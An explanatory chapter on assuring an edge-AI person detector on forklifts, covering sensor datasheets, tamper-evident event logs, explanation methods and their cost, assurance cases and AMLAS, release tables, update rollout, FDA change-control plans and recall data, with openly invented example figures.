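A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and reports how well it performs under different conditions. It describes the model but not the lens, the chip or the housing. *Machine Learning Sensors* (2022) proposed a datasheet for the whole device, like those that electronics manufacturers publish for ordinary sensors. *Datasheets for Machine Learning Sensors* (Stewart, Warden and colleagues, 2023) developed this into a template that covers the hardware, privacy and security, the training data, the model, the environmental impact and the performance of the complete device.

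They tried the template on a person detector about 27 millimetres square, which outputs a single number from 0 to 255. Volunteers stood 1, 3 and 5 metres from three copies of the sensor at three light levels. The light level made little difference, probably because people stood out against the room's background. Performance fell sharply between 3 and 5 metres. A forklift maker could reject the sensor on this result alone, because the truck's camera has to detect people 4 to 8 metres away.

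The sensor also did slightly better on men and on people with lighter skin. The paper gives both 38 and 39 as the number of volunteers, but its percentages fit 38, so only five people were in the group with the darkest skin. A group that small is enough to justify a larger test but not to measure the difference. A datasheet should therefore state the number of people behind each result.

Stewart and colleagues also wrote a datasheet for a commercial sensor, but left out details of its training data and model to protect trade secrets. They found it hard to compare the two products because one detected faces and the other detected people anywhere in the picture. They acknowledged that a datasheet depends on the manufacturer's honesty and can become outdated after an update. Independent certification would help, but none existed for these sensors.

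For the forklift, a datasheet needs at least these entries. The examples are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Build | version 4.2, with checksums for the network, runtime and camera firmware |
| Hardware | circuit board C in a sealed housing; results don't apply to board B |
| Results by slice | crouching in dim light: no misses in 2,995 independent staged encounters |
| Timing | at 40 °C and full load, 99.9% of frames on time |
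| Power | 15 watts on average, at most 22 |
| Outside the operating domain | rain: not tested, so the truck drives at walking pace in the yard |
| Known weaknesses | people behind reflective foil; fog on the lens after the cold store |

"Not tested" is useful because a buyer might otherwise assume that the camera works in the rain. The build version lets a site manager check whether the datasheet applies to the software version the truck reports.

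### The event log

The forklift's log could store one record of 64 bytes for every frame.

| Content | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Time and frame number | 12 |
| Hash, average brightness and contrast of the picture | 18 |
| Score and position of the likeliest person | 10 |
| Monitor state | 2 |
| Latency | 2 |
| Command, driver's pedals and truck speed | 4 |
| Build identifier | 8 |
| Check value against tampering | 8 |

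At 36,000 frames an hour, the record takes up 2.3 megabytes an hour and 4.6 gigabytes a year for each truck. It includes the highest score even when that score is below the threshold, so an investigator can tell whether the network nearly detected a person or found no sign of one.

The hash is a short number that the software calculates from the whole picture. Changing one pixel changes the hash, so it can show whether a saved picture is the one the network processed. But nobody can reconstruct the picture from the hash, so the device also keeps the last 30 seconds of pictures in memory, about 276 megabytes, and saves them when the driver brakes hard, the laser scanner stops the truck or the monitor raises an alarm. It should also save some pictures at random, because none of these triggers responds if the camera misses someone who then steps out of the way.

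The saved pictures raise a privacy problem because they show workers. Even without the pictures, anyone with the shift schedule could use the speed and pedal records to see how a particular driver works. The company should tell its workers what the truck records and rule out using the log in performance reviews. Blurring faces before saving a picture would protect workers, but the picture would no longer match its hash and might produce a different score in a replay. Encryption would protect workers without altering the pictures, especially if a safety officer and a workers' representative had to unlock them together.

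The company could keep version records for five years and frame records for one, which covers even the stricter reading of the Machinery Regulation. It could delete random pictures after 30 days and incident pictures once any investigation or court case ends. The regulation requires its records "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity to the authorities, so a company that also wants to use them to investigate accidents should check that it has a separate legal basis.

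To help detect tampering with the log, the device calculates a check value for each record from that record, the previous check value and a secret key. If someone alters a record, its check value no longer matches. But someone with the key could recalculate all the values, and deleting the last hour leaves a shorter log that still looks valid. To reveal both, the truck can send its latest check value to a separate server whenever it charges.

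When storage is full, a device that stops logging will not record the next accident, and one that overwrites its oldest data may erase the record of the last accident. The team should therefore specify the order in which the device deletes data. It could delete randomly sampled pictures first, then reduce older frame records to one per second, which cuts them to a tenth of their size. It should never delete incident or version records automatically, and it should warn the operator well before those are the only records left.

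A power cut can also destroy records. The device writes to flash memory in pages, and a 4,096-byte page holds 6.4 seconds of records. If the device waits until a page is full before writing it, a collision that cuts the power could erase the most important records. A small capacitor can keep the device running long enough to save them.

### Reconstructing a staged incident

The team can test the log on a closed track:

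1. Stage an incident with a dummy, such as a missed detection followed by hard braking. Film it and record the commands with external equipment.
2. Give only the truck's records to an investigator who wasn't there.
3. Ask which build was running, whether the dummy was in view, what the network detected, when the drive unit received a command and what the driver did.
4. Compare the answers with the film and the external recording.

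The 29 incidents should also include a power cut, a full memory, a wrong clock, a recent update and an altered record. Otherwise the test would cover only normal operation.

A good log should allow the investigator to tell these causes apart:

| What the records show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The person is in the picture, and the score is just below the threshold | an unsuitable threshold or the effects of quantization |
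| The person is in the picture, and the score is near zero | an unfamiliar scene or a corrupted weight |
| The score is high, but the latency is 160 ms | an overloaded processor |
| The device sent the command on time, but the speed didn't change | a fault in the connection, drive unit or brakes |

The log can record that a score was near zero, but not why. An engineer who wants to prevent another miss may need an explanation of the network's output.

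### Three ways to explain an output

A **saliency map** shows which pixels would affect the score most if they changed slightly. The software runs the network once on the picture and keeps the intermediate values. It then does one backward run through the layers to calculate the score's rate of change for each pixel. If the score were 3a − b for two pixels a and b, the rates would be 3 and −1. The software colours the pixels with the largest rates. Ordinary INT8 inference software usually can't do the backward run.

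An **occlusion map** shows how hiding each part of a picture changes the network's score. The software divides the picture into a grid, for example 7 by 7, covers one square with grey and runs the network again. If the score for "person" falls from 0.90 to 0.70, that square gets a value of 0.20. The software repeats this for all 49 squares. The map can also help explain a miss. If covering a roll of foil raises the score from 0.20 to 0.70, the foil was probably causing the miss.

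**Shapley values** come from game theory and divide the score among the regions of the picture. Suppose the network's score for "person" is 0.1 with everything hidden, 0.5 with only the head visible, 0.7 with only the safety vest visible and 0.9 with both. Uncovering the head first adds 0.4 to the score, and uncovering it after the vest adds 0.2. The head's Shapley value is the average of these, 0.3. The vest's, calculated the same way, is 0.5, and the two values add up to the full increase of 0.8. Occlusion would give the head 0.2 and the vest 0.4, which add up to only 0.6 because each part can partly replace the other.

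For n regions, the general formula is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of regions that excludes i, and v is the score with only those regions visible. With 49 regions there are about 5.6 × 10^14 sets, and evaluating them all at 10 ms each would take roughly 180,000 years, so programs such as SHAP estimate the values instead. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one prediction, as *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) explains.

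### What explanations cost on small devices

At 10 ms per run, an occlusion map of 49 runs takes 0.49 seconds, almost five times the forklift's 100 ms cycle. It could take much longer on weaker hardware such as microcontrollers. In *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (2026), a small image classifier took 159 ms per frame on an ESP32-S3. In *Tiny Collaborative Inference for Occlusion-Robust Object Detection* (2026), a detector took 3.2 seconds on a Coral Dev Board Micro. Neither paper measured explanations, so the last column is an estimate.

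| Network | One run | Occlusion map |
|---|---|---|
| Fast example network | 10 ms | 0.49 s |
| The forklift's network | 45 ms | 2.2 s |
| Classifier on the ESP32-S3 | 159 ms | 7.8 s |
| Detector on the Coral board | 3.2 s | 157 s |

*ApproXAI* (2025) warns that the extra time and energy make explanations less suitable for low-power real-time systems, and proposes approximate arithmetic to reduce both. But an engineer rarely needs an explanation while the truck is moving. The truck travels 6.6 metres in 2.2 seconds, so no driver could use the map in time.

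The simplest solution is to compute the maps later, while the truck charges. It could process one saved frame from each of a shift's 40 encounters in about 90 seconds.

A server would produce the map faster, but it has to run the same build as the truck, or the map might explain a different answer from the one the truck gave. The truck also has to send the picture, which takes about 0.7 seconds at 10 megabits per second. *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* (2026) compares such options by adding up computing and communication time, each weighted by its importance for the application.

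A third option is a simpler model whose reasoning people can follow, such as a short list of rules. This can work well for a few physical inputs, like speed and load, but such a model is unlikely to detect people in raw pictures. If it only imitates the network, the team has to check how well. *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service* measures this fidelity as

1 − (1/N) × Σ |f(x_i) − g(x_i)|

where f is the network, g is the simpler model and N is the number of inputs. The formula can be misleading when people are rare. If the network outputs 1 for the 2% of frames with a person and 0 for the rest, a model that always outputs 0 has a fidelity of 98% and explains nothing about people.

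Some methods avoid repeated runs. Class activation mapping (CAM), for example, uses values the network has already calculated. The last image-processing layer produces a small grid for each of many features, and CAM adds up these grids, weighted by how much each feature contributes to "person". CAM works only with certain network designs. Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Occlusion*, compared CAM with occlusion in a network that detects prostate cancer. On a server's graphics processor, CAM took 0.04 seconds per image section and used about 1.1 gigabytes of graphics memory, while occlusion took 1.06 seconds and used 36 gigabytes.

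Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, tested 67 versions of such fast maps on a skin-lesion classifier. Running the network and computing a basic CAM took 43–45 ms for 16 pictures, and the reported variants added at most 0.2 ms. The researchers measured these times in their own test environment. They chose the methods for a Cortex-M7 microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of working memory but did not run them on one, so the delay and energy use on that chip remain unknown.

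### Does the map reflect the network?

A convincing map may have little to do with how the network reached its answer. To check, the team can run a deletion test, removing the regions that the map ranks highest and seeing whether the score falls quickly. Dehghani and colleagues divided each picture into 196 squares, ranked them by importance and replaced them with blurred versions in 20 steps. They plotted the score for the original answer after each step, and a smaller area under the curve indicated a more faithful map. They also ran the test in reverse, starting with a blurred picture and restoring the highest-ranked squares first. In that test, a larger area indicated a more faithful map.

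They combined these results and the average fall in score into a fidelity measure from 0 to 1. They also shifted the pictures slightly and added noise, then measured how similar the maps remained, with 1 meaning identical.

| Map | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Basic CAM | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| CAM with everything below 60% of the maximum removed | 0.73 | 0.85–0.86 |
| CAM reduced to a single value | 0.05 | 1.00 |

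The single-value map was perfectly stable because it gave every part of the picture the same importance. A requirement for stability alone would therefore favour a useless map. The fidelity figures are relative to the other maps in the comparison, so a score of 0.94 doesn't mean the map is 94% correct. The classifier was right about only 67% of the test pictures, so even a faithful map would often explain a wrong diagnosis.

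In a deletion test, the score may fall only because grey or blurred squares make the picture unlike anything in the training data. Retraining the network on pictures without the highlighted regions can address this, but it takes much longer, and the network can learn the answer from the shape of the removed regions. Krebs and colleagues used a newer method that reduces this leakage without retraining. In their test, all three CAM-type maps were more faithful than occlusion, the slowest method.

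Another test randomizes the network's weights layer by layer and recomputes the map. A random network has learned nothing about people, so its map should look different. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in 2018 and found that some popular methods produced almost the same map as before, one that mainly traced edges in the picture. The forklift team can run the test in minutes, and a method that fails it isn't worth further work.

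### Do explanations lead to better decisions?

A faithful map can still be unhelpful. Krebs and colleagues estimated usefulness by comparing the faster maps with occlusion maps, which earlier work had found medically meaningful. A pathologist then reviewed the two most promising methods and found that both picked out relevant patterns. Neither the comparison nor the review measured whether doctors made better diagnoses.

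The forklift team could test whether the maps are useful by planting known causes in recorded misses, such as foil, a fogged lens or a corrupted layer, and asking engineers to identify them. Half the engineers would see maps, and the other half would see only the pictures and the log. Some of the maps should be deliberately misleading. If engineers found 55% of causes without maps, 70% with good maps and 30% with misleading ones, the maps would do more harm than good if more than 37.5% of them were misleading. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement from 55% to 70%, the team would need about 160 independent judgements in each group.

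The main objection to explanations is that they can make people trust a system more than they should. Dehghani and colleagues cite experiments with mixed results. In a 2015 study of medical decision support by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, fuller explanations increased trust but also led participants to rely on the system too much. Less detailed explanations led them to doubt the system and rely too much on their own judgement. In a 2023 online experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues, 410 people decided which mushrooms were safe to pick. Those who saw explanations of an app's suggestions made better decisions, and their trust matched the app's reliability more closely. The effect evidently depends on the task and the explanation. A team therefore shouldn't assume that explanations help, and should measure users' decisions, not just ask how much they trust the system.

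Even an accurate map shows only where the network found evidence, not what that evidence was. If the map highlights a worker's chest, an engineer may conclude that the network recognises people, when it actually recognises safety vests and will miss a visitor without one. The engineer can find out which it is by staging the same encounter with and without the vest. When engineers use a map to choose the next test, a misleading one wastes an afternoon of testing, but showing the driver the same map as proof that the camera works could get someone hurt.

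## Approving a release and keeping the evidence valid

The forklift company's safety manager has to decide from all the test results whether build 4.2 may control trucks that drive among people. An assurance case can support that decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The best-known kind is the safety case, which the nuclear industry began using in the 1950s, as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins report in *Safety Cases* (2020).

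### An assurance case for the forklift

In this invented example, the main claim is that build 4.2 is acceptably safe for slowing forklifts near people within the documented operating domain. Four smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera misses at most 1 encounter in 1,000 in every slice. | staged encounters in each slice | dummies look like real workers to the network | 12 misses in 600 encounters just after the cold store |
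| Commands arrive on time. | eight-hour runs at 40 °C and full load | trucks in use never carry a heavier load of programs | in one run, the external recorder counted fewer commands than the truck's log |
| The truck slows to walking pace if the camera fails. | 299 successful trials for each cause | the drive unit doesn't depend on the camera's processor | none so far |
| Drivers fail to brake in time in at most 1 of 50 cases that the camera misses. | a closed-track trial with the camera switched off | drivers are as alert at work as on the track | reports of near misses on night shifts |

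*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) describes five ways to deal with a challenge to a claim. The team can show that the challenge is wrong, change the system or the argument, add evidence that a test or document is reliable, add a claim about how people operate the system, or monitor for the problem in use. If the team traces the missing commands to a loose recorder cable and repeats the run successfully, that challenge was wrong, but the team should keep a record of it. The misses after the cold store are real, so the team has to change the system or the argument.

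Counter-evidence can also make a new claim necessary. In Hawkins's insulin pump example, experience with earlier pumps shows that their materials can cause allergic reactions, a hazard missing from the developers' list. Once the developers add it, the case needs a new claim with its own evidence.

### AMLAS and the SINTEF framework

AMLAS is a method for building the part of a safety case that deals with machine learning. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. For the forklift, they would look like this:

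1. **Scoping.** The team decides which of the truck's safety requirements the camera must meet, taking the driver and the laser scanner into account.
2. **Requirements.** It turns them into measurable requirements for the network, such as the limit on misses.
3. **Data.** It specifies what the training and test pictures must contain and checks that they do.
4. **Learning.** It trains the network and tests it during development.
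5. **Verification.** People who didn't develop the network test it on pictures that the developers haven't used.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the network on the truck, tests it in realistic scenarios and lists the errors it expects, with the truck's response to each.

At the end of each stage, the team fills in a template for that part of the argument. The team may have to return to an earlier stage, for example to collect new pictures after a failed verification. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked example for a car's pedestrian emergency brake, counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces.

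AMLAS assumes that the requirements for the whole system are correct, so applying it wouldn't reveal that the driver's 1 in 50 was a guess. It also requires the team to show that its test platform represents the real device, which matters a lot for edge AI, but it gives no detailed guidance on how to support that claim. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* is more specific. It has engineers rerun the design-stage tests on the target hardware and add tests of execution time, memory and power consumption.

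In one AMLAS example, a detector is right in only 80% of frames, so the system checks whether a pedestrian appears in most of several consecutive frames. This would help less on the forklift, because misses tend to cluster within an encounter.

*Edge AI Systems Verification and Validation* (2025), a chapter by researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF and their partners, argues that traditional methods for checking software and hardware don't fully cover edge AI, which also includes data and its own layers of AI technology. Its broader framework combines assurance cases with model- and data-driven engineering and the requirements of each application area. The forklift team could use AMLAS to build the argument for the network, and a framework of this kind to connect that argument with the evidence about the chip, the camera and the drive unit.

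### Challenging the case

An independent assessor should ask for the original records as well as the summary, and challenge at least these points:

- whether the team fixed the slices before testing and later dropped any
- how many different people, sites and days the encounters came from
- which runs the team excluded, and why
- whether the tested build's checksum matches the one on the trucks
- which numbers in the risk table are guesses
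- whether one cause, such as dim light, could defeat the camera, the monitor and the driver together

*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for each doubt, the assumptions behind it and its possible impact. The reason matters most when the team dismisses a doubt, because a later reviewer can then check whether the dismissal still holds.

Critics, most prominently Leveson (2011) in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, object that preparing a safety case invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and ignore the rest. A standard example is the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. According to Hawkins, the accident report called the aircraft's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool", but also concluded that a properly prepared one would have prevented the loss.

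Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, accepts the point about bias and says this is why British and Australian offshore regulators challenge each case rigorously. He rejects Leveson's statement that offshore oil had much higher accident rates under safety cases, because she gave no source for it. Hawkins addresses bias by having developers look for challenges each time they extend the argument, before outsiders review it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) goes further by proposing a countercase, a full argument that the main claim is false.

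These replies are sensible, but there is little evidence that they work. Hawkins illustrates his method with one simple example. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, call the criticism credible and the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. They add that most other safety activities have the same problem, so the useful question is whether an alternative works better. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a case free of confirmation bias. The forklift company should therefore also use protections that don't rely on anyone's open-mindedness. It can fix thresholds before testing, use testers who don't report to the development manager, and pay somebody to write the countercase.

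### The release table

The release table puts the main results on one page. All the entries are invented, and each "at most" or "at least" figure is a 95% confidence limit.

| Requirement | Threshold | Result | Conditions tested | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, crouching in dim light | at most 1 in 1,000 | none in 2,995; at most 1 in 1,000 | staged encounters at two sites | pass |
| Misses, just after the cold store | at most 1 in 1,000 | 12 in 600; at most 32 in 1,000 | staged encounters in the first minute | **fail** |
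| Misses, dust on 30% of the lens | at most 5 in 1,000 | none in 598; at most 5 in 1,000 | staged encounters with real dust | pass |
| Unnecessary slow-downs | at most 1 an hour | 0.85 an hour; at most 0.95 | 75 normal shifts on ten trucks | pass |
| Frames on time | at least 99.9% | 99.97%; at least 99.95% | 20 eight-hour runs at 40 °C and full load | pass |
| Slowing down after a camera failure | fails in at most 1 of 100 cases | no failures in 299 trials; at most 1 in 100 | closed track, each cause tested separately | pass |
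| Drivers know the limits | at least 90% of drivers | 29 of 29; at least 90% | written test of randomly chosen drivers | pass |

The team stopped the cold-store test after 600 encounters because the build had clearly failed. It can retrain the network, heat the lens or narrow the operating domain, which is the quickest option. A sensor at the cold-store door could limit the truck to walking pace for two minutes, long enough for the lens to clear. The claim that the camera meets its limit in every slice would then exclude the two minutes after the cold store, when the truck drives at walking pace. The decision would change from "fail" to "restricted use" without any change to the network's weights.

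People will still be near the cold store, so the team can't just delete the row. If 0.5% of the fleet's encounters happen in that period, that is 10,000 a year, and according to the risk table 100 of them would involve a person on a collision course. With only the driver and the laser scanner to prevent them, there would be 0.2 collisions a year, five times the limit for the whole fleet. Adding a camera that misses 32 people in 1,000 would reduce that to about 0.006. The camera therefore has to stay on, and the lower speed gives further protection because it shortens the stopping distance from 3.45 metres to 1.05 metres.

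The restriction needs its own tests, since the door sensor can fail too. It may also be impractical at a site where 10% of encounters happen just after the cold store, because trucks there would spend much of the day at walking pace.

### Which evidence expires

An approval applies to one build in one set of conditions. After a change, the team has to work out which claims relied on the old version.

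| Change | Evidence that expires | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | miss rates, robustness, monitor thresholds, effects of bit flips | fresh staged encounters in every slice, false alarms, fault injection, a timing check |
| New compiler or runtime | timing, outputs of the old build, effects of bit flips | stage-by-stage comparison, replay of the staged encounters, timing under load, fault injection |
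| New camera or camera firmware | everything measured from the old pictures | fresh staged encounters in every slice, monitor thresholds, timing from exposure to command |
| New site | average miss rate, false-alarm rate, list of slices | a survey of conditions, normal shifts, staged encounters in any new slice |
| New program on the same processor | timing and availability | eight-hour runs under load, restarts |

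A replay is more convincing after a compiler change than after retraining, because only retraining can fit the network to the recorded encounters. If the new build processes the raw frames of all 2,995 recorded encounters without a miss and delivers its results on time, it would have passed the original test. Timing results don't carry over in the same way. Swami's experiment showed that the same network on the same board can meet or miss its deadline depending on the processor, runtime and precision.

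The hazard list and the trials with drivers usually remain valid after a software update, but somebody should confirm this in writing. Hawkins and colleagues require teams to carry out the deployment stage of AMLAS for every update, not just the first release. If a change or a field report gives reason to doubt the case, Hawkins suggests temporarily limiting operation, or even halting it, until the team has assessed the change or report.

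### Rolling out an update

The company can first run the new build in shadow mode, in which its output doesn't control the truck. The truck can't run both networks within 100 ms, so it can run the new build on the day's saved frames while it charges and report where the two builds disagree.

Next, ten trucks might use the new build for a week, working about 400 hours in total and encountering people 2,000 times. If the build missed 5 people in 1,000, five times the limit, it would miss ten, but probably none of them would be on a collision course. A week without an accident is therefore weak evidence about the miss rate, so the staged tests have to come first. The trial is better at revealing software crashes, late frames and false alarms. The team should decide in advance what will end it, such as more than eight restarts in 400 hours. A build that restarts at the permitted rate of one per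 100 hours would exceed that threshold only about 2% of the time.

Each update needs a digital signature. The company calculates a hash of the complete build and signs it with a secret key, and the truck checks the signature with a matching public key before installing anything. This check blocks altered or forged updates, but it does not show that the build works properly.

The truck should keep the previous build in a second storage area. After an update, it processes its reference images while still parked. If the results are wrong or the device doesn't start, it returns to the previous build. The rollback has to restore everything, because an old network combined with new camera firmware is a build nobody has tested. Old versions can also contain security holes, so the truck should accept one only if the company still approves it.

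Some trucks will miss updates because they are in repair or have no connection. They can keep using the old build while its evidence remains valid, but a notice withdrawing that build cannot reach a truck that is offline. The company could make each approval expire after 30 days unless a signed message renews it. A truck without a valid approval would drive at walking pace.

### Changes approved in advance

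In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. For AI that developers retrain regularly, this can be slow. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve specified future changes together with the original device. It has three parts:

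- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for making and testing them, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The maker of a heart monitor might plan to retrain its network once a year on new recordings, with the same inputs and the same intended use. If the new version passes every test in the protocol, the company can release it without another application. If it fails one, the plan doesn't cover the release. Adding detection of a new disease would normally need a new application. The FDA has guidance on these plans. TechTarget reports that the guidance is non-binding and that the FDA finalised it at the end of 2024 to simplify the approval of AI-enabled devices.

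The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance is a separate document covering the whole life cycle of AI-enabled devices. It was still a draft when Swami cited it in April 2026, so manufacturers should check the FDA's website for a final version. Swami writes that it "requires" companies to assess robustness under foreseeable conditions of use, but draft guidance isn't binding.

The forklift company could write a similar plan. It might allow retraining with new pictures from the cold store but exclude new cameras and any extension of the operating domain. The plan would reduce negotiation, but every retrained build would still need the tests in the table above.

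### What recalls reveal about reliability

Approval doesn't prevent later problems. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared devices with the agency's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recall events. Seventy-nine of these events (43%) occurred within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared through the FDA's usual route. When the study ended, 108 were still unresolved.

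| Cause, according to the manufacturer | Recall events | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement errors | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazards | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazards | 13 | 76,257 |

The 43% refers to recall events, not devices. The study counts a separate event for each device a recall covers, and a device can be recalled more than once. Only 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year. Many AI devices are also new, so the database can contain only early recalls for them. The study's survival analysis allows for this and still shows the highest risk at the beginning. After the first year, the share of devices with a first recall grew more slowly, by about 1.6 percentage points a year over the next two years and 0.9 a year over the two after that.

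Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Neither result proves a cause. For example, large companies may sell more units and look harder for faults. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers. However, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) also found more recalls among devices without information on clinical studies, in a sample of 903.

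Recall data can show which kinds of problems led to action and when, but not the failure rate, because they omit the number of uses and the failures that nobody noticed. Some recalls may have nothing to do with the AI, and Lee and colleagues excluded software fixes that manufacturers didn't label as recalls. A device may have no recalls because it works very well or because its owner isn't checking for failures.

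### Estimating misses that nobody reports

Outside observers can fill some of these gaps. In December 2025, the driverless-car company Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles because the vehicles could drive past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported about 20 such cases since August, using footage from cameras on its buses. Waymo had updated the software in November, but the district reported more cases afterwards. The bus cameras were valuable because they recorded violations whether or not the cars' own software detected a problem.

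The forklift company needs a similar source, since its camera can't report the people it misses. One option is to compare two incomplete lists. Suppose that in one quarter, hard braking by drivers reveals 60 missed people, cameras on the warehouse ceiling reveal 40, and 12 people appear on both lists. If the two methods are independent, the estimated total is

60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The lists contain 88 different people, so about 112 of the estimated 200 misses went unnoticed. With 500,000 encounters in a quarter, 200 misses is a rate of 0.4 per 1,000, which is within the camera's limit. But the two methods probably aren't independent. A person directly in front of a truck is likely to appear on both lists, while someone at the edge of a dark aisle may appear on neither, so the true total could be much higher than 200.

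Another option is to measure how often drivers report a miss. If they report 10 of 50 misses staged on a closed track, the reporting rate is 20%, and 40 reports from the warehouse suggest 200 misses. With 50 trials, the true reporting rate could be from 10% to 34%, so the total could be between about 120 and 400. Drivers may also report a larger share of misses on a test track than on a busy shift, which would make the estimate too low.

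A random audit depends less on such assumptions. The company picks 3,000 encounters at random from the ceiling cameras' footage, and reviewers check whether the truck's log contains a command to slow down in time. At 30 seconds per encounter, the review takes 25 hours. The sample should cover many trucks, sites and days. The team should also add extra encounters from rare slices and report their results separately. If the reviewers find nine misses in the main sample, the rate is 3 in 1,000, with a lower 95% confidence limit of about 1.6 in 1,000. The claim in the assurance case is then almost certainly false, and the trucks should slow down until the team has found the cause.
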